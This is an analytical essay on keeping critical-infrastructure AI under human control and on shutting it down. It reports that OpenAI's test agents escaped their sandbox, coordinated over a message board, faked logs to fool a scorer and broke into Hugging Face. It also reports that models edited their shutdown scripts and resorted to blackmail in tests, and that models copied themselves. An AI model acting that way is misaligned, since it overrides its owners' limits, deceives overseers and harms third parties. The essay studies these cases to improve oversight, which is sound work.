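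Some evidence suggests that better design would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the gain. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reviews research showing that making people decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces overreliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require this.

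The law tends to assume that human overseers perform better than they do in experiments. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk AI to interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it when necessary. Those duties have not taken effect yet, so there is still time to test whether real operators can meet them. Without such tests, a company could satisfy the rule by assigning a tired operator to click "approve".

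### Too fast to oversee

A software failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 showed how little oversight can do at high speed, although no AI was involved. On 1 August, faulty software sent unintended orders to the stock market, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Courthouse News puts the eventual loss at more than $460 million.

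An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened, according to Compliance Week, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them in time. Once trading began, Knight lost about $10 million for every minute staff spent working out what was wrong.

A simple limit could have stopped most of this without anyone having to understand the fault. Software that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have found millions going out when there should have been 212. The SEC found that Knight had no such check and that its risk controls could not enforce the firm's own capital limits.

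A 2010 rule already required brokers to control their access to the market to avoid endangering themselves, other traders or the financial system. But the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital 12 million*. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had lost. Regulation of this kind probably works only if someone tests the safeguards before they are needed.

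Investors had to rescue Knight, which later merged with another firm, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. That may not be enough to make other firms cautious. In the trading example, a $460 million failure would cancel the second firm's advantage only if it happened more often than about once every 21 years. Few managers stay in their jobs that long, so many could skip the checks for a whole career and appear to have made the right choice.

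AI would widen this speed gap between machines and overseers. Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal from effective control, and warn that AI acting at machine speed can take irreversible steps before anyone has reviewed them. But speed varies greatly between systems. Payments and grid frequency change within seconds, whereas staff planning tomorrow's maintenance have hours. The second premise can therefore hold for maintenance planning even if it fails for payments.

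### Google's data-centre cooling

Sabien mentions that in 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. At first the AI only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly.

The system went from adviser to controller in about two years. Packt Hub explains that carrying out its recommendations had required too much effort and supervision from operators. Since the advice was also good, Google stopped requiring a person to carry out each step. This is close to what Sabien predicts, and it happened without pressure from a careless rival. The same could easily happen to Genie.

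Google kept control in the other two senses. People no longer approved each action, but they could still step in, and they added limits on what the AI could do. Every five minutes the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best ones that satisfy a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then verifies those actions, according to ITWeb, and human operators supervise the process. ITOps Times lists eight safety mechanisms.

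Direct control also saved less at first. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reports that savings started at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months, compared with 40% under the advisory system. The 30% and 40% figures may not be strictly comparable. If they are, Google accepted a less efficient system in return for less work, which suggests that convenience can matter as much as performance.

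Cooling is a relatively easy test. Temperatures change slowly, the company owns everything involved, and a mistake would probably just overheat some servers. A national grid is harder in all three respects. The case shows that a company can hand over decisions and still keep them within limits, but it provides little evidence about whether this would work with an AI that looked for ways around those limits.

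### Gradual disempowerment

The danger Sabien describes requires an AI with harmful purposes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even without such an AI. They observe that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought.

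The second kind of influence, workers' ability to refuse to work, is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that wants to cut off power to a rebellious city needs engineers who will do it, and a power company that treats its staff badly enough will face a strike. If AI could do all this work, workers would lose that leverage even if they kept the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that systems that depend less on people would gradually serve them less, and that capable AI would pursue any harmful incentives in those systems more effectively.

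The losses would also reinforce each other. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence the government, which might otherwise have protected the workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain wealthy but no longer decide much or, in the worse version, be unable to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind.

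If this is right, a utility could keep perfect control of its own AI and people could still lose control of the power system as a whole. Each company's AI would do what its managers asked, and the managers would ask for whatever kept the company in business. Overriding one AI would not help much, because the pressure comes from all the others.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. He argues that the feedback in it only makes things worse, while people passively watch as they lose their livelihoods. History suggests they would fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

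The objection weakens the idea that AI would take over smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance would probably be strongest where job losses are visible, so a control room that just stops replacing retired staff may provoke very little.

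A second objection is that handing over work is not the same as losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when these no longer offer a realistic way back. A utility, for example, can check whether its staff could still run the grid by hand and whether its contracts let it replace the AI.

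AI-run companies would also still have human owners, who would presumably notice if the companies stopped serving them. Power would therefore be more likely to collect in a few people's hands than to pass to machines. That may be little comfort to everyone else, but the owners could still change course, provided they understood what their companies were doing and none of them feared that acting first would ruin them.

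The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore seems possible but far from inevitable, and it is hard to say when it might happen or how likely it is. They admit that they have no concrete plan for preventing it. For critical infrastructure, their most useful point may be that, although safety manuals don't mention it, the need for human workers is itself a form of control.

### Limits in place of approvals

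The best answer to most of these problems is to let the AI act alone within narrow bounds instead of having people approve every step. Separate equipment then overrides the AI when it reaches those bounds. For example, a pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure whether a person, an ordinary program or a superintelligence caused the rise, so nobody has to understand the cause or react in time.

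The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts the AI's authority, its connections and the damage it could do. The AI gets only the permissions it needs, people can undo its actions, and a few dangerous actions still require approval. Researchers are also working on ways to supervise AI models they do not trust.

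Limits can be much cheaper than checking. If the second trading firm capped its total orders and this blocked 50 good trades a day, it would lose $4,500 a day, compared with $86,000 for checking every trade. The cap would also rule out a disaster like Knight's. The careful firm could then nearly keep up with the careless one, which greatly weakens Sabien's claim that firms that keep control must lose. A rule imposing the same cap on every firm would remove most of the remaining difference.

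But someone has to choose the limits well. An AI could do harm through many actions that are each permitted, for instance by changing the charging times of thousands of electric cars so that they all draw power at once. Engineers can limit the total, but only if they think of doing so. A hostile superintelligence would presumably be better than they are at finding harmful combinations of permitted actions.

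The overriding equipment must also be independent of the AI. Many modern protective devices are small computers, and an AI that can change their settings is not really under their control. Stopping isn't always safe, either. Shutting down a boiler does little harm, but people lose power if a grid's protective equipment disconnects too many lines. The equipment may save the transformers without preventing the blackout. Similarly, a circuit breaker that halts a payment system may protect the system, but it still interrupts payments.

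The more ordinary danger is that people loosen the limits themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent had written standing rules that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each exception probably saved someone an annoyance. Control room operators under pressure to cut costs could widen their AI's permissions in the same way, through a series of small changes that each look sensible.

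The same users were much more careful about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the agent's plans compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may disagree with plans more often because plans leave more room for taste. Even so, the difference suggests that an operator should have its staff focus on the few decisions that set the AI's limits, and have someone outside the control room approve any change that widens those limits.

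## Stopping an AI that acts on its own and removing it

If limits fail, or people loosen them too far, an AI may start doing things that nobody wanted. People would naturally try to switch it off, and could reasonably expect this to work. An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The most capable models need racks of specialised chips, in buildings that companies own, guard and supply with electricity. The owner can end the program, cancel its passwords or cut the power to the rack. Companies often withdraw faulty software, and few would hesitate to withdraw an AI that was damaging their equipment.

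But a switch helps only if someone decides to use it in time, and the organisation then has to manage without the AI.

### From noticing to replacing

Stopping an AI and doing without it takes six steps:

1. Notice. Someone, or some monitoring software, picks up a sign that the AI is doing something unusual.
2. Judge. People work out whether the sign is serious.
3. Decide. Someone with the authority to stop the AI chooses to do so.
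4. Halt. The AI stops running.
5. Remove. People lock away or delete the remaining copies and undo what the AI left behind, such as accounts it created.
6. Replace. Staff, ordinary software or another AI take over the work.

An off switch speeds up only the shutdown itself. Suppose a bank can shut down a faulty payment AI in ten seconds, but takes two days to notice the fault, three hours to assess it and five hours to get permission. The AI can then do damage for just over 56 hours, and a faster switch would shorten that by at most ten seconds.

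### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet against the company's intentions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, partly because many of its tasks seem to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model.

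OpenAI stopped them, and we know unusually well how long that took, because OpenAI's technical report gives many of the times to the minute. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes and replied, and an internal service for distributing software became their message board. After that, people at OpenAI had several opportunities to act:

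| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | OpenAI reports no halt. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. | They took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
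| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC. | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. | They told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely. |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so the first three rows all describe chances to prevent the break-in. Someone at OpenAI had seen the message board more than six weeks earlier, so noticing was not the main problem.

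The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but it may have a fairly innocent explanation. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about agents probing a network could have looked like the test working normally. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. Infrastructure operators would often face the same difficulty. An AI that reroutes power during a storm is doing its job, and a harmful rerouting might look much the same at first.

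What people had noticed also didn't reach everyone who needed to know. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had come across it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or see why it mattered. Each group had part of the information, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests seems to have had all of it.

OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, which it fixed without changing the agents. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board existed, and on 8 July its agents found a new way to build one. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. A utility could easily make the same mistake by repairing whatever its AI had misused and then switching the same AI back on.

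Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the way in, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose AI was responsible. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to run a freely available model on its own computers.

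This is encouraging for victims of such attacks, but a victim can only shut the AI out. The AI can try other targets until its owner halts it.

### Five and a half hours

The alert of 19 July came on a Sunday, just after 5 a.m. in California. OpenAI's earlier alerts, on 27 June and 5 July, also fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing slowed its response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

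In the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first halt, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took administrator-level control of a computing cluster. The damage stayed limited, partly because the agents were only trying to pass their test, but five hours would be a very long time on a power grid.

Once people decided to stop the agents, though, they succeeded without having to cut the power to a data centre or disconnect a country from the internet. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the halt, and says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. This is good evidence that people will stop an AI that acts on its own, at least when it runs on its developer's own machines and isn't trying to stay on.

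Clearing up took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, and two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version still running. A full list of where the model was running would have helped. A company that uses a popular AI tool in hundreds of departments might find such a list even harder to make.

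What the agents left behind was also dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Halting the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the later ones needed only the stored keys and code.

### The independent investigation

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that people can't trust. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the attack on Hugging Face up to 13 July but excluded OpenAI's response, so they neither confirm nor dispute the company's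 account of how it stopped the agents.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents organised themselves to some extent. One handed out hundreds of tasks, and some set up programs to send information to the others after their own runs had ended. Stopping one agent would have done little because the others would still have had its results, so responders need to be able to stop the whole group at once.

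The attack was fading before Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. A large share of the agents stopped running around the start of 12 July, including every central coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, so part of the decline may have been luck.

Their report also raises a problem for operators who have to judge quickly whether an alert means that an AI is misbehaving. They will usually start with its logs, and some of the agents tried to falsify their own records so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their solutions as honest. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain output that an agent had faked. OpenAI says that no such attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked output unless the two reports mean different logs. The faked entries were small, obvious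 tests, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

The investigators also had far too much to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that some had lied. An operator in a hurry would have even less time to check the agents' work.

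### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI has since changed how it handles such alerts. It is extending software that checks the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given kind across the company, and working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

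Automatic termination would be a circuit breaker, since nobody would have to make a new decision. The 30-minute rule still relies on people, but anyone who wants to continue the test now needs a reason to think the alert is false, whereas on 27 June someone would have needed a reason to stop it.

If OpenAI had met both 30-minute targets on 19 July, it would have paused the agents by about 13:03 UTC, well before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because it is meant for cases of doubt. The responders had already worked out which test was causing the activity, and they seem to have been fairly confident, wrongly, that they could let it continue.

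OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible because these models openly described what they were doing in their reasoning, but relying on every future model to do so would be risky. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

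The rule would also be harder to apply to infrastructure. If OpenAI pauses an evaluation for an hour, it loses some research time. If an AI is balancing a power grid and nobody else is ready to do it, an hour's pause could cause the damage the pause was meant to prevent. A utility that wants a rule like OpenAI's therefore needs a replacement ready before the alert comes.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

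The US Department of Defense has tested how quickly a large organisation can replace an AI it relies on. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

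This was a contract dispute. Nobody claimed that Claude was out of control, and it did nothing to prevent its removal, so the case doesn't show whether people could stop a hostile AI. It does provide a rare measurement of dependence, the harm that removing a system already in use would cause.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have discovered late that they depended on Claude. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, says that after the raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked a contractor whether the military had used Claude in it. Michael began to wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next operation, and realised that there was no alternative in place. He was worried about losing the AI rather than being unable to remove it, but both problems come from relying on one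 system that nobody can quickly replace.

Removal was slow at first. After the order, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, including to help identify targets. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

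Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, why removing the AI was hard. Palantir, a software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's intelligence analysis and targeting system, and would have to rebuild some of them. Developers would lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

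Some people also didn't want to comply. Several thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and some delayed replacing it because they were still building things with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. An order to remove a dangerous AI would presumably meet less such resistance, but only if staff believed it was dangerous, and many would defend an AI that had worked well for them for a year.

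The removal took a little over seven months. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was more than a month after Hegseth's deadline (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). By December the military had managed without Claude for about two months. An appeals court had meanwhile upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

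Both sides can use this result. An organisation with millions of members removed an AI it had built into wartime operations, and did so faster than Saunders's estimate would suggest. Michael says that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, although he is not a neutral witness. But seven months is much too long if the AI is working against you. If Claude had been dangerous, the Pentagon would have had to choose between using it for months and switching it off during a war. Some tasks could have continued without Claude, since staff were already doing a few of them by hand in Excel, but we don't know how many.

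The Pentagon also replaced one AI with others. Michael concludes that the military needs several models so that it can drop any one of them, which seems sensible. But having several suppliers does not make it easier to manage without AI. Four suppliers would help very little if a fault affected all the leading models, or if people stopped trusting AI in general.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

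In his essay *Un-unpluggability* (2023), the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut explains why people can't always just unplug a troublesome system. He argues, among other things, that the system may grow too quickly or too quietly for anyone to notice in time, and that it may have enough spare parts or copies to survive the loss of some of them. People may depend on it, and it may be able to defend itself or spread to new places. Sourbut's account also applies to companies and computer viruses.

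His factors are useful because they affect different steps. People take longer to notice a quiet system, and copies make a system harder to remove. Dependence mostly affects the decision, because people put off a shutdown that would hurt them. The Hugging Face agents acted fast and left a lot behind, but nobody depended on them, so OpenAI could stop them as soon as it wanted to. Claude didn't spread or defend itself, but it took seven months to replace because so many people were using it. An AI that ran a national grid might act as fast and leave as much behind as the Hugging Face agents, while people depended on it as they did on Claude. Its operator could reduce that dependence much more easily in advance than during an emergency.

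Neither case tested self-defence. Sabien's argument depends most on this factor, because an AI that doesn't resist being switched off leaves people time to deal with the other problems.

### The off-switch game

An AI could resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death. Whatever its goal, it will usually achieve less of it once it stops running, so staying on is a useful step towards almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

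*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, examines when a machine would not disable its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot is uncertain how much a person would like the result of an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The model assumes that the robot's goal is to do what the person wants, and that the person knows whether the action is good.

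Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it waits, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the decision to the person and has no reason to disable the switch.

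The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to the person | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In general, if *p* is the chance that the action is good, acting alone is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p*. Deferring is therefore better by 10(1 − *p*), which falls to zero when the robot is certain that the action is good. The robot then has no reason either to disable the switch or to respect it, and any small disadvantage of waiting would make acting alone the better choice.

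People also make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 10*p* − 10*e*, which beats acting alone only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure still gains by deferring, one that is 90% sure does equally well either way, and one that is 99% sure does better by ignoring the person.

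Human overseers may not be good enough for this. In Anthropic's trial with its coding agent, testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the person in the example allowed every good action and 86.4% of the bad ones, deferring would be worth about 2.5, barely more than acting alone. Better overseers would therefore give the AI more reason to accept oversight, and would also catch more of its mistakes.

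The model is more useful as advice on design than as a prediction. It assumes that the robot is trying to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is. A robot that was confident in the wrong goal would not gain from deferring, because it would see the person's objection as an obstacle. Developers also don't build today's language models to calculate values like these. But the result suggests that an AI could become less willing to stop as it becomes more capable and more certain, which is also when operators are likely to rely on it most.

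### Shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models would resist being shut down. In experiments published in 2025, a model had to solve a series of easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The shutdown depended on a small program that the model could find and edit.

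Some models edited it so that they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. The instruction made this much rarer, but most people would want it never to happen.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the instructions contradicted each other. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. They concluded that the models were probably trying to complete their task, and that a drive for self-preservation was not needed to explain the resistance.

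Palisade then ran many more tests with clearer instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that this greatly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. In some versions of the test, a model did so up to 97% of the time. Resistance also varied with details that shouldn't matter much, such as where in the instructions the order to allow the shutdown appeared.

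Anthropic tested a different sort of resistance in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models from several developers handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them tried to blackmail him. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the results are a poor guide to how often blackmail would happen in practice. But they show that an AI could try to prevent a shutdown by pressuring the person who decides on it, without interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

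The Google DeepMind researchers seem to be right about much of the original result, since changing a sentence made such a large difference and a survival instinct would probably not vanish so easily. But the motive matters less to someone trying to stop an AI, because one that keeps a pump running to finish its task is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive. Ambiguous instructions are also common, and few operators would think to state in every task that a shutdown takes priority. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

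In the tests, the shutdown program was a file the model could reach. A power company can avoid this by putting the switch on separate equipment that its AI cannot contact. The separation has to hold in practice, since the Hugging Face agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool that OpenAI had not meant them to have. The company could test its arrangements by switching off the AI without warning on a quiet day, from outside the AI's network, and having staff work without it until the next morning.

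## Shutting down computing, networks or power: means and costs

A power company can switch off its AI from outside only if it knows which machines the AI is running on. Sabien's fourth reply covers cases where nobody can remove the AI that way. People would then turn off something larger that the AI needs, such as a group of data centres, the internet or the electricity supply, and accept the damage to everything else that uses it. How much they would have to turn off depends mostly on how far the AI has spread.

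### One place or many

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward if it exists only in data centres. Someone has to find the buildings and cut off the machines. If the AI has spread widely across personal computers, they don't know whether shutting it down is technically possible. All three work at MIRI, so even people who share Sabien's worries accept that an AI confined to data centres can be shut down.

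AI models have become better at copying themselves. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they could not reliably complete key steps of the process, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that by May, a model in a test had copied itself across machines on three continents. People can also copy models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that today's leading models are small enough that a stolen or leaked one could very likely run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors. If only a few people had the file, authorities might still be able to stop it from spreading further.

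If an AI can copy itself, responders have to keep removing copies faster than it makes them, so sustaining the search matters more than removing a large share on the first day. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and responders remove 99% of them on the first day, then stop. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be over 1,000 again within a week. If responders instead remove 60% of the copies every day, the total falls by a fifth each day, even though each remaining copy still makes another. In this example, responders win only if they keep removing more than half of the copies each day.

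Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a complete shutdown doesn't undo what an AI has already done. The Hugging Face agents' leftover keys are an example.

### From one model to the whole grid

People could turn off at least six things, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| What people turn off | What this would do to the AI | What else it would disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Stop it wherever its developer and partners run it | Work that relies on that model |
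| One company's data centres | Stop every model there, including copies nobody has listed | The company's other services and customers |
| All large AI computing | Stop any AI that needs many chips, and most training of new models | AI services everywhere |
| A country's internet | Cut most of its links into, out of and across the country | Payments, communications and many public services |
| The global internet | Slow or stop copying and coordination worldwide | The same services in every country |
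| The power supply | Stop machines in the area that have no backup power | Nearly everything, including water and heating |

A broader shutdown is not always more effective. Turning off computers stops the AI running on them, but cutting the internet only isolates it. Copies of the AI keep running, and people then have to find them without using the internet.

Even the narrowest options involve several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). OpenAI's models also run on cloud services that Microsoft and Amazon sell, using computing that OpenAI does not operate, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Similarly, "Anthropic's data centres" are mostly other companies' buildings.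 Amazon owns the largest one listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is in Indiana. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego, and a site that large is easy to find.

### Where the chips are

The narrow options would be enough if a few owners held nearly all the computing that a dangerous AI could use. Ownership is quite concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites held 44% of the world total in September 2026.

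Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the five big owners switched off all their AI chips, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s would still be running, nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The remaining chips have many owners, so no single AI could easily gather them all. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small fraction of them would be enough.

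Shutting down only the leading developers would leave even more AI computing running. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing combined at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's share was growing. Some chips are also hard to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the AI computing there.

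Concentration therefore helps a great deal in stopping an AI that is still under its developer's control, and in preventing anyone from training a stronger one. It helps much less once copies of the AI are running outside the developer's control.

Turning off all large-scale AI computing would be expensive. The chips that run chatbots and agents are also used to select what people see on Instagram and to serve thousands of cloud customers. But homes would still have electricity, and hospitals would still have their ordinary computers. This is probably the broadest shutdown that would not directly endanger many lives, as long as essential services can manage without AI.

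### Chips that need a licence to run

Chip makers could make this kind of shutdown faster by building chips that need a current licence to keep running normally. Each chip would accept only a licence with a regulator's digital signature, which nobody could forge without the regulator's secret key. The licence would expire after a set time, and the chip would then stop or slow down until it received a new one. In an emergency the regulator would stop issuing licences, which would work even if nobody could reach the data centre.

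If licences last a week and expire at different times, half of the chips will still be running three and a half days after the regulator stops renewing them. Daily licences would cut that to 12 hours, but every chip would then shut down if a fault stopped the regulator's system for a day. The secret key would also be a very attractive target for a thief or a hostile AI.

No such system was close to ready in 2025. Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating, which is for technologies that lack even a working prototype. They gave their highest rating to data-centre controls, such as kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. They also rated tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as ready. A government that wanted a faster off switch could therefore start with data-centre controls and add controls built into chips later.

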